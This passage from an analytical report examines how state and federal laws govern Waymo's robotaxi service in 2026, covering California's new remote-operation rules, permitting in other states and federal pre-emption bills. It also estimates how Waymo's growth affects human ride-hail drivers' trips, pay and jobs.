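- **Cars without manual controls:** remote staff must be able to put the car in neutral, move it as an emergency official directs, or turn it off.
- **Reporting:** the company must send the DMV data on its response times every quarter, and the DMV must publish summaries.

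SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the fines. Once officials ask for a technician, the company has 30 minutes before it faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each car still in the way of police, firefighters or an ambulance. Other violations carry civil penalties of up to $5,000. The money goes to the city or county that brings the case.

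Two of these duties will affect Waymo less than they seem to. Its current cars have steering wheels, so the rule about cars without manual controls applies more to vehicles like Zoox's pod. The location rule covers remote drivers. A June version of the bill defined a remote driver as someone who steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026). If the final law kept that definition, Waymo's agents in the Philippines can keep working there, because they only give advice.

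Earlier versions of the bill were much stricter. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticized a version that required one remote worker for every three cars. The California Legislature's *SB 1246* describes the changes that followed.

| | Early version | Amended version | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote workers | One for every three cars | One for every five cars | No ratio in the summary |
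| Technician's arrival | Within 10 minutes | Within 20 minutes, 90% of the time | Immediate dispatch, with the DMV to set guidelines on arrival times |

Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in California in September 2026. Requiring one worker for every five cars would have meant about 420 workers on duty there at all times, six times as many as Waymo had worldwide in February. Most of them would have had almost nothing to do on a normal day. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, argued that the ratio had no connection to how often the cars ask for help, and the California data supports this. A requirement to answer within a certain time, even during a power cut, would address the actual problem better. A labor union, SEIU California, sponsored the bill, so jobs may have been part of the appeal of a fixed ratio.

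The $10,000 fine will probably apply very rarely. The Austin blockage lasted about three minutes. The ambulance delay in San Francisco might not have qualified either, since city staff called Waymo again only 27 minutes after their first call, and nobody has published when the car finally moved. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, cites another borderline case, in which a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into a driverless car stranded near a grass fire and move it.

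Even the maximum fine is only roughly what a Waymo takes in each month, at 137 rides a week and about $16 a ride. The duty to send a technician immediately could matter more, because it applies from the first minute and a company can be fined for ignoring it. How much it helps depends on the arrival times the DMV chooses, and those guidelines aren't due until July 2028. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars on the road by the end of 2027, six months before it has to comply.

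## Which state rules allowed this footprint, and which states have held out?

In March 2026, Waymo's ten areas were in five states, and only California had reviewed the service in any depth before letting it open. Arizona, Florida and Georgia each had a law that allowed driverless cars on the road if they met a short list of conditions. Texas had a similar law and didn't start enforcing a permit requirement until May 28, so Waymo opened in four Texas areas before it needed a permit there.

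New York, Massachusetts and Washington, DC, have held out. Their laws were written for cars with human drivers, so opponents of robotaxis only have to block new legislation.

### Who regulates what

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets standards for vehicle equipment such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. States register cars, license drivers, write traffic laws and decide whether a car needs a human driver.

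Driverless cars blur this division because the software is both part of the vehicle and its driver. When a Waymo passes a stopped school bus, NHTSA can treat the incident as a defect and local police can treat it as a traffic violation. No federal standard specifies how well the software must drive, so states can set their own conditions.

Cities have the least power, although they run many of the streets, buses and emergency services that the cars affect. Many states bar cities from making their own rules, which is called pre-emption. The usual argument for it is that a car can't follow a different rulebook every time it crosses a city boundary. That is a good reason for uniform driving rules, but a weaker one for stopping a city from keeping robotaxis away from a fire.

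| State | Main driverless law | What a company must show | Who can suspend it | What cities may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Executive orders in 2015 and 2018, statute in 2021 | A written statement that the cars obey the law and can stop safely, and a plan for police | State transportation department | Enforce traffic law |
| California | 2012 statute, with new DMV rules in April 2026 | Test miles and a safety case for the DMV, and a passenger safety plan for the CPUC | DMV or CPUC | Enforce traffic law and order cars out of emergency zones |
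| Texas | 2017 and 2025 statutes | Written statements about the cars, and a plan for emergency workers | State DMV, after notice and time to fix the problem | Enforce traffic law |
| Florida | 2019 statute | Compliance with federal standards, a safe stop after a failure, and insurance | Nobody, because there is no driverless permit | Enforce traffic law and charge fees at airports |
| Georgia | 2017 statute | A safe stop after a failure, registration and insurance | Nobody, because there is no driverless permit | Enforce traffic law |

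Only California publishes trip data.

### California's two permits

The California DMV's current rules for driverless cars date from April 28, 2026, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the nation. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

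The 50,000-mile requirement is small for an established operator. Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so it covers that distance in about two hours. The safety case is probably harder, because the company has to explain why its cars are safe.

The new rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather it drives. If the agency could only suspend a whole service, it might hesitate to act over a single fault. The November order that took Waymo off California's freeways was a narrower restriction of this kind.

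Police in California can now send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to law firm Covington's summary of the rules, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The CPUC regulates Waymo as a charter-party carrier, the legal category that also covers limousine companies. It leaves road safety to the DMV but requires Waymo's passenger safety plan to explain how riders will find the right car, how they can reach staff during a trip, what happens if someone threatens them, and how the service works for people with disabilities.

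### The August 2026 approval

On August 14, 2026, the CPUC let Waymo offer paid driverless rides in a much larger territory and use the Ojai van. The approval covers 18 counties. It adds Sacramento, San Diego, and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*).

The dates in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) show that this was Waymo's slowest expansion so far.

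| Waymo filed | CPUC approved | Days | Territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County |
| January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
| March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 | More of the Peninsula, including San Jose |
| January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 | 18 counties |

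The 2022 application was for Waymo's first permit to charge for driverless rides, and the commissioners had to vote on it. Staff can approve later expansions without a vote.

Waymo caused some of the latest delay. The DMV approved the larger territory on November 21, 2025, and Waymo took 68 days to file with the CPUC, compared with eight or nine days for each of the previous two expansions. Three months after the filing, CPUC staff asked how Waymo stops children from riding alone and how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered in two weeks. The CPUC took another three months to approve the expansion, although nobody had protested the new answers.

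San Diego's transit agency and its taxi advisory committee protested the original filing. The agency feared that stalled Waymos would block its buses and trolleys, and cited the San Francisco power cut. It also said that robotaxis would hurt the taxi industry and that cities and counties should have a say in whether they get the service.

CPUC staff ruled all of this out of scope. Their job was to check whether the passenger safety plan met the commission's existing requirements. The DMV was responsible for road safety, and local control was a policy question for a separate proceeding. Waymo had argued that the commission had settled the local-control question years earlier, when it refused to give cities a veto because vetoes would create a patchwork of rules.

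Local governments had faced the same limit in 2024, when the City of South San Francisco, San Mateo County and the Los Angeles transportation department were among those protesting Waymo's expansion (California Public Utilities Commission, 2024). Commission staff approved the expansion anyway, and the commissioners upheld the decision that June after several protesters asked for a review.

California therefore supervises Waymo much more closely than Texas does, but its cities have hardly any more say than Texas cities over whether Waymo operates there. The main exception is that California cities can now order the cars out of an emergency zone.

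*Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, calls the state's permitting notoriously slow but treats the CPUC news as progress.

The commission is also revising its own process. In September, Baker (2026) proposed in *Track 1A Decision* that staff be allowed to approve routine exemptions without a commissioners' vote, such as letting a company use cars its parent company owns. The proposal also covers airport service and how companies disclose changes to where and when their cars drive. It leaves whether children may ride alone to a later decision. Waymo's account holders in California must be at least 18, but the company has offered accounts to teenagers aged 14 and over in Phoenix since 2025.

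### Texas: a permit the state must issue

Texas legalized driverless cars in 2017 without requiring a permit. Senate Bill 2807, which took effect on September 1, 2025, added a permit requirement. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that the state couldn't enforce the requirement until May 28, 2026, 90 days after its final rules took effect.

The bill's sponsor argues in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) that trucking companies should be able to install safety equipment without turning their independent contractors into employees. The sponsor's statement doesn't mention driverless cars. The final bill kept the trucking provision, but most of its text concerns automated vehicles.

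To get a permit, a company has to acknowledge in writing that its cars:

- can obey traffic law
- carry a recording device
- have a driving system that complies with federal law
- can stop safely if the system fails
- are registered in Texas
- carry the required insurance

The company must also certify that it has given the state police a plan telling emergency workers how to deal with the cars. The department must approve any application that meets these requirements. The permit is free and never expires. The company doesn't have to submit test results or a safety case, so the process is closer to registration than to a safety review.

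Texas can take away a company's permit for dangerous driving, but the process is slow. The department must first find that a car is not in safe operating condition and that its driving has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It then sends the company a notice with its evidence and gives it a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the company doesn't certify a fix, the department issues a decision. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, which can take another 10, and any suspension starts only when the review ends. The company can then request a hearing, and if the hearing doesn't happen within 60 days, the company automatically gets its permit back.

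In Texas, the department can suspend a company's permit immediately if the company fails to update its contact information, vehicle details or emergency plan. It can't suspend a permit immediately because a company's cars keep driving past school buses.

The injury threshold also excludes most of what Austin residents complain about, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles warns that it is unlikely to act on complaints below it. Driving past a stopped school bus might well meet the threshold, blocking an ambulance is less likely to, and blocking a lane for ten minutes almost certainly wouldn't. California's DMV, by contrast, restricted Waymo's freeway driving although nobody had been hurt.

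When police cite a driverless car, the 2025 law treats the driving software as the operator, and the citation goes to the company that holds the permit. The current text in Counsel Stack's *Texas Statutes* shows that the law also kept the 2017 ban on city regulation. The older wording, quoted in City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*, also barred state agencies from regulating the cars, but the legislature removed that part. State agencies still may not discriminate against automated vehicles.

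### Arizona, Florida and Georgia

Arizona Governor Doug Ducey used executive orders to allow testing in 2015 and, in March 2018, to set conditions for cars with nobody inside. The legislature put similar rules into statute in 2021. A company must give the state a plan for police and a written statement that its cars meet federal and state law and can reach a safe stop by themselves. Waymo also needed the permit Arizona requires of any ride-hail company, which it received in January 2018.

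Arizona's light rules didn't prevent it from acting quickly. Later in March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and Governor Ducey suspended Uber's testing within about a week. But that depended on the governor wanting to act, and a long series of minor failures is less likely to get a governor's attention than a fatal crash.

Florida's law, which took effect on July 1, 2019, allows a car to operate with no human aboard if the car meets federal standards and can stop safely after a failure. It also requires robotaxi networks to carry at least $1 million of insurance. Local governments can't tax driverless cars or add their own requirements, although airports and seaports can charge fees. Georgia's 2017 law has similar conditions on safe stops, registration and insurance.

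Neither state created a special permit for driverless service, so state officials have none to suspend while Waymo fixes a problem. Police there can ticket a car, and NHTSA can oversee a recall. Florida would probably need a court or a new law to copy California's freeway order.

Nevada, which Waymo entered after March, chose something in between. Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) announced permits for Tesla, Waymo and Aviari in the county that includes Las Vegas. The permits limit Tesla to 5,000 cars in the first year, and Waymo and Aviari to 1,000 each. Nevada evidently didn't set higher limits for companies with more driverless experience, since Waymo had far more than Tesla. Waymo's limit is unlikely to matter soon, because the company had only a little over 1,200 cars in the whole Bay Area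 in September. The companies still need the county's permission to serve the Las Vegas airport.

### What the public can see

California's data are much better than any other state's, which made them useful for checking Waymo's growth. They also include every collision, however minor. Hubbard reports that Waymo's California cars had 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though they drove 18% more miles. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters the CPUC has published in this format.

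The CPUC tightened its reporting rules in late 2024. Companies must report citations and stoppages as well as collisions, and notify the commission of a collision within one day, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*.

The biggest gap in the data is location, because Waymo redacts the trip counts for individual census tracts. The public can't tell whether a poor neighborhood gets a thousand rides a week or none, and cities can't work out which streets the cars crowd. Waymo has a plausible commercial reason for hiding the numbers, since a competitor could use them to choose where to open. But the commission could publish them a year late, or for larger areas, without revealing much to competitors.

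Stoppages are harder to interpret. In a filing about the San Francisco power cut, Waymo noted that nobody can be certain a car needed the remote help it received unless an expert reviews the stop. That is a fair caution about the totals, but also a reason to publish more detail about each stop.

Since Texas's permit requirement took effect, anyone can look up online how many vehicles a company is authorized to run there, a number that California's trip reports don't include. *Waymo dominira registracijama vozila* (2026), a Serbian news item, gives Waymo's total in June as 577, ahead of 317 for its competitor Avride. Waymo's total is a bit more than the roughly 500 that its rounded city figures suggest for September, perhaps because the state's list includes spare and test cars.

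The lookup doesn't show how many rides those cars give or how far they drive, so Texans can't use it to calculate a statewide crash rate. Local records are also limited. ABC13's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) found that Houston has no public incident dashboard and that Austin's listed only one collision so far in 2026. Austin's dashboard has missed most collisions before, so this is weak evidence that there was only one.

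Arizona, Florida and Georgia do not publish counts of robotaxi trips or miles. For those states, the public relies on Waymo's announcements and the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA.

### New York, Washington, Boston and Minneapolis

New York State requires a licensed person in the driver's seat, even during tests. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies run limited robotaxi services outside New York City. She withdrew the proposal in February because it didn't have enough support in the legislature. Unions and taxi drivers had opposed it, largely over jobs.

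New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn with a specialist at the wheel, but those permits lapsed in spring 2026. Renewing them would have let Waymo collect more data but not carry passengers without a driver, because the city can't override state law. The state legislature would have to change the law before Waymo could open in the largest taxi market in the country.

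Washington, DC, allows testing with a human operator, but the city council must legalize driverless service before Waymo can open there. Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*, reported in mid-November that a bill had stalled amid disagreement over job losses and public safety. Although the headline describes the bill as failing, the article's summary refers to a delayed vote. This makes little practical difference because unfinished bills expire when the council's two-year session ends at the turn of the year.

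A change in the city's law wouldn't open the whole Washington region either, because much of it is in Virginia. Pope (2026), in *Virginia doesn't have driverless cars yet*, expects the Virginia legislature to consider a bill in 2027. Until then, a Washington service might have to stop at the Potomac River, short of the region's two Virginia airports.

In Massachusetts, a 2016 executive order set up a system for supervised testing, but Waymo has acknowledged that it can't offer rides in Boston until the state legalizes driverless cars. In 2025, Boston councilors proposed an ordinance that would require a human safety operator in every car and a study of the effects on workers. A safety operator would remove most of the financial reason for running a robotaxi. Waymo had no public service in Boston by November 2026.

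Minnesota had no law that expressly allowed or banned driverless cars when Waymo announced its plans for Minneapolis in November 2025. The city council passed a resolution on robotaxis, and the mayor vetoed it. Council resolutions usually state a position rather than make law, so the veto probably changed little, and the state legislature's decision matters much more.

Illinois is still discussing tests. Malevska (2026) reported in October, in *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated*, that Illinois lawmakers could return to a bill on testing self-driving vehicles and studying their role in public transit.

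Party doesn't fully explain the pattern, because these places are mostly run by Democrats and so is California. California passed its law in 2012, when robotaxis were a distant prospect and few drivers had reason to fear them. Legislatures that take up the question now do so while Waymo's failures are in the news and organized drivers are lobbying them.

### Would a federal law open the rest?

At a Senate hearing on February 4, 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, argued that federal rules should replace differing state requirements and that the United States risked losing its lead to China. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, objected that Waymo was making this argument while buying vans from a Chinese company.

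The main House bill is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, sponsored by Representative Bob Latta of Ohio. It would require companies to prepare a safety case and would stop states from regulating how automated driving systems perform. It would also let a manufacturer exempt 90,000 vehicles a year from federal equipment standards, up from 2,500. The higher limit would help companies whose vehicles have no steering wheel. Waymo's current cars don't need the exemption, so Waymo would benefit mainly from the restriction on state rules.

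The dispute is mostly about whether federal rules would set minimum requirements that states such as California could exceed, or would override any stricter state rules. Safety groups object that, if federal rules override theirs, states could lose their powers before NHTSA has a working standard to replace them. Their objection is strong because California acted on Waymo's failures much faster than NHTSA did. But a company planning to operate in dozens of states can also reasonably complain about preparing a different safety review for each one.

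Even a ceiling might not open New York to robotaxis. States would presumably keep their traditional power to license taxi services. A law requiring a person in the driver's seat could count as either a driving rule or a vehicle performance rule, and the courts would probably have to decide which.

San Francisco wants federal rules for a different reason. Its officials can't regulate Waymo themselves, so they took their complaints about stalled cars to Washington (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). They support Representative Kevin Mullin's bill on autonomous vehicles that block emergency crews, which ABC7 San Francisco identifies as the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. The bill's national standards would also cover cities whose states bar them from writing their own rules.

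Federal agencies can also change some rules without Congress. NHTSA sent a proposed rule on automated vehicles to the White House for review on May 6, according to the law firm Venable's newsletter, *The On-Ramp* (2026). In July, the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how the cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such a rule would move NHTSA further into an area that states have always regulated. It could also pre-empt state rules on the same subject, because federal law prevents states from setting a different standard where a federal one applies.

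Waymo lobbies by recruiting allies as well as by testifying. In February 2026, it urged people in Washington, DC, to write to city officials in support of driverless service. Its 2024 expansion in California drew 81 supportive responses to the CPUC, and its 2026 application drew 29. The supporters included business groups, organizations for blind people and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which joined a Waymo public education campaign in 2017. Blind people have their own reason to want a car they can use alone, so lobbying doesn't fully explain their support. The responses to the CPUC had little legal weight, because its staff were only checking whether Waymo had met the existing requirements.

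Opponents lobby too. In the opinion article *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Trial lawyers have money at stake, but that can't explain most of the resistance. The protesters in California were local governments, a transit agency and taxi groups, and the arguments in New York and Washington were largely about jobs.

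Congress has little time left to settle any of this. Its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

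## What has Waymo's growth meant for human ride-hail drivers?

By the end of 2025, Uber and Lyft drivers in cities with robotaxis were completing fewer trips an hour, and in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco their hourly pay had fallen. Waymo probably caused some of this, but nobody has separated its effect from that of other changes in those cities.

Worldwide, Waymo is still far smaller than Uber. secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026) reports 4.1 billion Uber trips in the third quarter of 2026, up 16% in a year. At that rate, about 1.9 million trips an hour, Uber matches Waymo's half million weekly rides in about 16 minutes. The figure includes deliveries, but Uber was already providing more than a million passenger trips an hour in August 2024, enough to match Waymo's weekly total in under half an hour.

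### Waymo's share of the market

Waymo's share in California is much larger. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* confirms that no other company charges for robotaxi rides there. *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California* (Donnelly, 2025) puts Uber and Lyft together at 25 to 27 million trips a month in the state, attributing the figure to the CPUC. On that basis, Waymo had just under 4% of the market in September 2025. A year later it gave 1.53 million rides a month, which would be 5% to 6% of the market if the Uber and Lyft total hadn't changed.

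Waymo's share in California's main cities must be higher than its statewide share, because most of the state has no Waymo service. The research firm YipitData estimated that in June 2026 Waymo took 15% of ride-hail spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian summary of a Business Insider article.

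State data allow a rough check of Waymo's share of ride-hail trips in San Francisco. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), a paper on dispatch software, cites CPUC records showing about 170,000 completed Uber and Lyft trips a day in the city in 2019. In June 2026 Waymo provided about 45,000 rides a day across California, and roughly 57% of its cars in the state were in the Bay Area, which suggests about 26,000 rides a day there. If all of those were in San Francisco and Uber and Lyft were back at their 2019 level, Waymo would have 13% of the three companies' combined rides. The true share could be lower because some Waymo rides were in the suburbs, or higher because Uber and Lyft may never have recovered fully from the pandemic.

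Waymo charges more than its rivals, so its 15% share of spending corresponds to about 13% of trips. The two estimates are therefore closer than they seem.

Older estimates of Waymo's share in San Francisco are higher. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) gave YipitData's estimate as 27%, and the Economist's *The economics of self-driving taxis* (November 2025) put the share at possibly more than a fifth. Waymo almost certainly didn't lose enough customers to explain the difference, since its California rides grew by about three-quarters between April 2025 and June 2026. The estimates probably cover different areas. As Waymo's zone spread into places where it was less popular, its share of the whole zone could fall while its ridership rose.

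Drivers in the middle of Waymo's service zone will notice the cars much more than these averages suggest. USC Schaeffer surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026 and found that they still used Waymo far less than Uber and Lyft, but Waymo doesn't serve most of the county.

### What drivers earn in cities with Waymo

The most detailed American evidence comes from Gridwise, which makes an earnings-tracking app for drivers and sells analysis of the data. In January, Gridwise (2026) compared human drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with drivers nationwide, using data through the end of 2025. Trips per hour fell 5.3% over a year in the five cities and 2.6% nationwide. For a driver who had completed two trips an hour, the gap between those declines is about two trips in a 40-hour week. Hourly pay before tips rose about 2% nationwide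 but fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

Gridwise has records of more than 800 million trips, so small differences between cities are unlikely to be due to chance. But Waymo picked big, mostly warm cities, so the five aren't a random sample. Each also had its own local problems. Los Angeles, for example, had wildfires in January 2025, unrest that June, and a long slump in film and television work. The entertainment workers in USC Schaeffer's survey reported financial strain.

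A slump like that could hurt drivers even without robotaxis. *Driving the Gig Economy* (2024), a Census Bureau working paper based on tax records, found that ride-hail driving is a much more attractive fallback than taxi driving for people who lose their jobs. If studios lay people off, fewer customers can afford a ride and more people start driving, so each driver gets fewer trips.

Comparing the cities makes it even harder to blame Waymo for everything. The trip figures below come from Gridwise's earlier analysis, *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?*, and the fee figures come from its later one, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. The fee rate is the share of the fare that Uber or Lyft keeps.

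| City | Trips per hour, change over a year | Platform fee rate, change from Q2 2024 to Q2 2026 | Waymo's share of spending, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −5.1% | −46.3% | 15% |
| Los Angeles | −9.9% | −3.3% | 15% |
| Phoenix | +0.9% | −12.9% | 16% |
| Austin | +1.3% | −18.4% | not available |
| Atlanta | not available | −28.7% | not available |
| Nationwide | −2.7% | +6.9% | not available |

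Waymo's share is nearly the same in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, yet trips per hour fell by a tenth in one of them and rose slightly in another. The columns cover different periods, so the comparison is loose, but local conditions matter a lot.

The fee figures suggest Waymo may be costing Uber and Lyft more than it costs their drivers, at least in San Francisco. The median fee there fell from $3.10 a trip to $1.64, while the median price to riders stayed at $16.95. Drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Across the five cities, average bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, while a separate category of incentive pay fell from $0.41 to $0.18.

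One plausible explanation is that competition from Waymo keeps Uber and Lyft from raising prices much, but they still have to pay enough to keep drivers on the road, so they accept a smaller cut. A statewide cause, such as a change in insurance costs, can't explain the drop in San Francisco's fee rate, because the rate in Los Angeles barely moved.

Higher quarterly earnings also don't prove that driving became a better job. Drivers may have worked longer hours, or the less committed ones may have quit, which would raise the average even if no individual driver earned more. Gridwise warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in the market.

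Drivers have fared worse in Los Angeles, where they have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Some may have chosen to drive less, but falling trips per hour could explain that choice.

### What drivers report

Drivers describe a larger effect than the data show. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* quotes experienced drivers in Austin whose earnings had fallen by 30% to 40% in a year, and almost all of them blamed Waymo.

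Waymo could hardly have caused a drop that size across Austin with only about 100 cars there. At 20 rides a day each, they would take at most 2,000 trips a day from human drivers. For that to be 35% of the market, Austin would need to have only about 5,700 ride-hail trips a day, a thirtieth of San Francisco's 2019 total. The drivers may well have lost that much money, especially if they worked mostly downtown, but something else must explain most of the loss, perhaps a surplus of new drivers, which would feel much the same to them.

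In August 2026 the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union told city council members that its members had seen lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo arrived in June 2025. Landymore (2026), in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, reports that the union has no hard data and relies on complaints and earnings screenshots that drivers share in a group chat. Drivers are more likely to post a screenshot after a bad week. Atlanta also wasn't among the cities where Gridwise found falling hourly pay in 2025, though Waymo had only just started there, and its fleet has grown since.

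Uber could answer much of this question because it handles bookings for both human drivers and Waymos in Atlanta. It knows how many requests went to each and what drivers earned before and after Waymo's arrival. Outsiders would need data on trips, working hours and pay for the same streets and months to judge the effect, and no public source has all three.

### New trips or lost trips?

A Waymo ride takes work from a human driver only if the customer would otherwise have used Uber, Lyft or a taxi. Some riders would have driven, taken the bus or stayed home. According to The Economist, robotaxis have raised overall taxi demand in San Francisco.

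YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* uses emailed receipts from Uber customers in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix to compare 268 people who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used it. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by 13.8% among the people who took up Waymo and by 13.2% among the others. Over the same period, total rides per person, including Lyft, rose from an average of 22.8 per half-year to 25.3 among the Waymo users and fell from 12.9 to 11.4 among the others.

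Taken at face value, the data show that nearly all of their Waymo rides were additional, but the true share is probably lower. People often try a new taxi app when they start going out more, for example after moving or selling a car, and those people would have taken more Uber trips if Waymo hadn't existed. The sample is also small, and its members were already unusually heavy Uber users. YipitData describes the result as an association and doesn't claim that Waymo caused it.

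Studies of other companies' services have used stronger designs. In Wuhan, China, researchers analyzed more than 200,000 daily records of taxi drivers' income and estimated that Baidu's robotaxis reduced it by 10.9%. They used difference-in-differences, which compares income changes for drivers exposed to robotaxis with changes for those who weren't, so that a citywide slump isn't counted as an effect of the robotaxis. But Baidu's rides in Wuhan were very cheap, while Waymo charges more than Uber and Lyft, so American drivers would probably lose less at a similar stage.

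The same method gave a better result for drivers on a ride-hailing platform that assigned robotaxis to some customers more or less at random. Customers who got one took 23.2% more rides a week afterward, and their demand for human drivers also rose.

The two results can both be right. When an app offers both robotaxis and human drivers, a customer who likes the robotaxis opens the app more often and sometimes gets a human driver. Wuhan taxi drivers who aren't on the app get none of that extra business. If the same holds in the United States, drivers should do better where customers book Waymos through Uber or Lyft than where they use Waymo's own app. Waymo's plan to offer its own app in Austin and Atlanta from 2028 would then be bad for drivers there.

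### How a lost trip changes hourly pay

Suppose 100 drivers in a city together complete 200 trips an hour and earn $12 a trip before expenses. Each makes $24 an hour. Now suppose robotaxis take 10% of the trips.

| What drivers do | Trips per driver per hour | Hourly pay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 2.00 | $24.00 | |
| All 100 stay | 1.80 | $21.60 | −10% |
| 5 leave | 1.89 | $22.74 | −5% |
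| 10 leave | 2.00 | $24.00 | 0% |

In the last row, hourly pay hasn't changed, but ten people have lost their driving income. Total pay has fallen from $2,400 an hour to $2,160 in all three cases. Hourly pay is a poor measure of the harm because it recovers as drivers quit. Ride-hail drivers can quit easily, and the same Census Bureau paper found that low-earning taxi drivers left the trade faster once Uber-style services reached their city.

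Take-home pay falls by more than the table shows for drivers who stay. Suppose each trip costs $2 in fuel and wear, and each hour costs another $4 for things like insurance and car payments. Before the loss, a driver keeps $16 an hour. With 1.8 trips an hour, the driver keeps $14, a drop of 12.5%.

Waymo had a 13% share of trips in San Francisco. If every Waymo ride had replaced one with a human driver, human drivers would have lost 13% of their trips. If half had, they would have lost about 7%. But the gap in trips per hour between San Francisco and the national average was only 2.4 percentage points, so either many of the Waymo rides were new or some human drivers had already left.

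Drivers' pay also depends on which trips the robotaxis take. Uber and Lyft raise prices when customers outnumber drivers, and many drivers plan their week around those hours. Extra robotaxis on a Friday night make these price increases smaller, so drivers could lose 10% of their trips and considerably more than 10% of their pay. Long freeway trips also tend to pay well, and Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in November 2026 has returned some of them to human drivers, at least for now.

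UCLA Anderson Review describes theoretical work in which adding self-driving cars to a ride-hail platform need not harm drivers, and might even help them, depending on how the platform assigns trips. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber could send robotaxis the short downtown trips and leave drivers the airport runs, or do the reverse. Drivers can't see how Uber assigns trips, so they can't check whether it is treating them fairly.

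### The jobs Waymo creates

Waymo still needs people to charge, clean and repair its cars, respond to the cars' requests for help, and collect them when they break down. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarizes research describing robotaxis as spreading a driver's work over several other roles. Leah Kaplan, who worked on a George Washington University study of these jobs, says in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that people forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing".

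Some of that work is unpleasant. A depot worker interviewed in *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) had found human feces in the back of a car, and worse. Uber drivers also deal with messes, but they can watch their passengers and usually charge a cleaning fee. Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymos, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026).

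Waymo doesn't publish a count of its depot workers, so the number of jobs supporting its cars is a guess. If a human driver completes 80 trips in a 40-hour week, 500,000 weekly rides would take about 6,250 full-time drivers. Keeping 70 remote agents on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time people, half of them in the Philippines. If each of the roughly 3,650 cars Waymo had in March needed two hours of cleaning, charging and repair a day, the depots would need another 1,300 or so full-time workers.

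That is roughly one new job for every four driving jobs the rides would have supported, or closer to one for every two if half the rides were new. The estimate leaves out engineers, roadside crews and factory staff, and it assumes two hours of depot work per car each day. But depot staff would need to spend more than nine hours a day on each car to create as many jobs as the rides would have, which would make the service very expensive.

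Depot jobs can still be better than driving for the people who get them. A ride-hail driver is usually an independent contractor who pays for the car and has no guaranteed wage. But many people drive because they can fit the hours around children or another job, which a depot shift doesn't allow.

### What the companies and unions want

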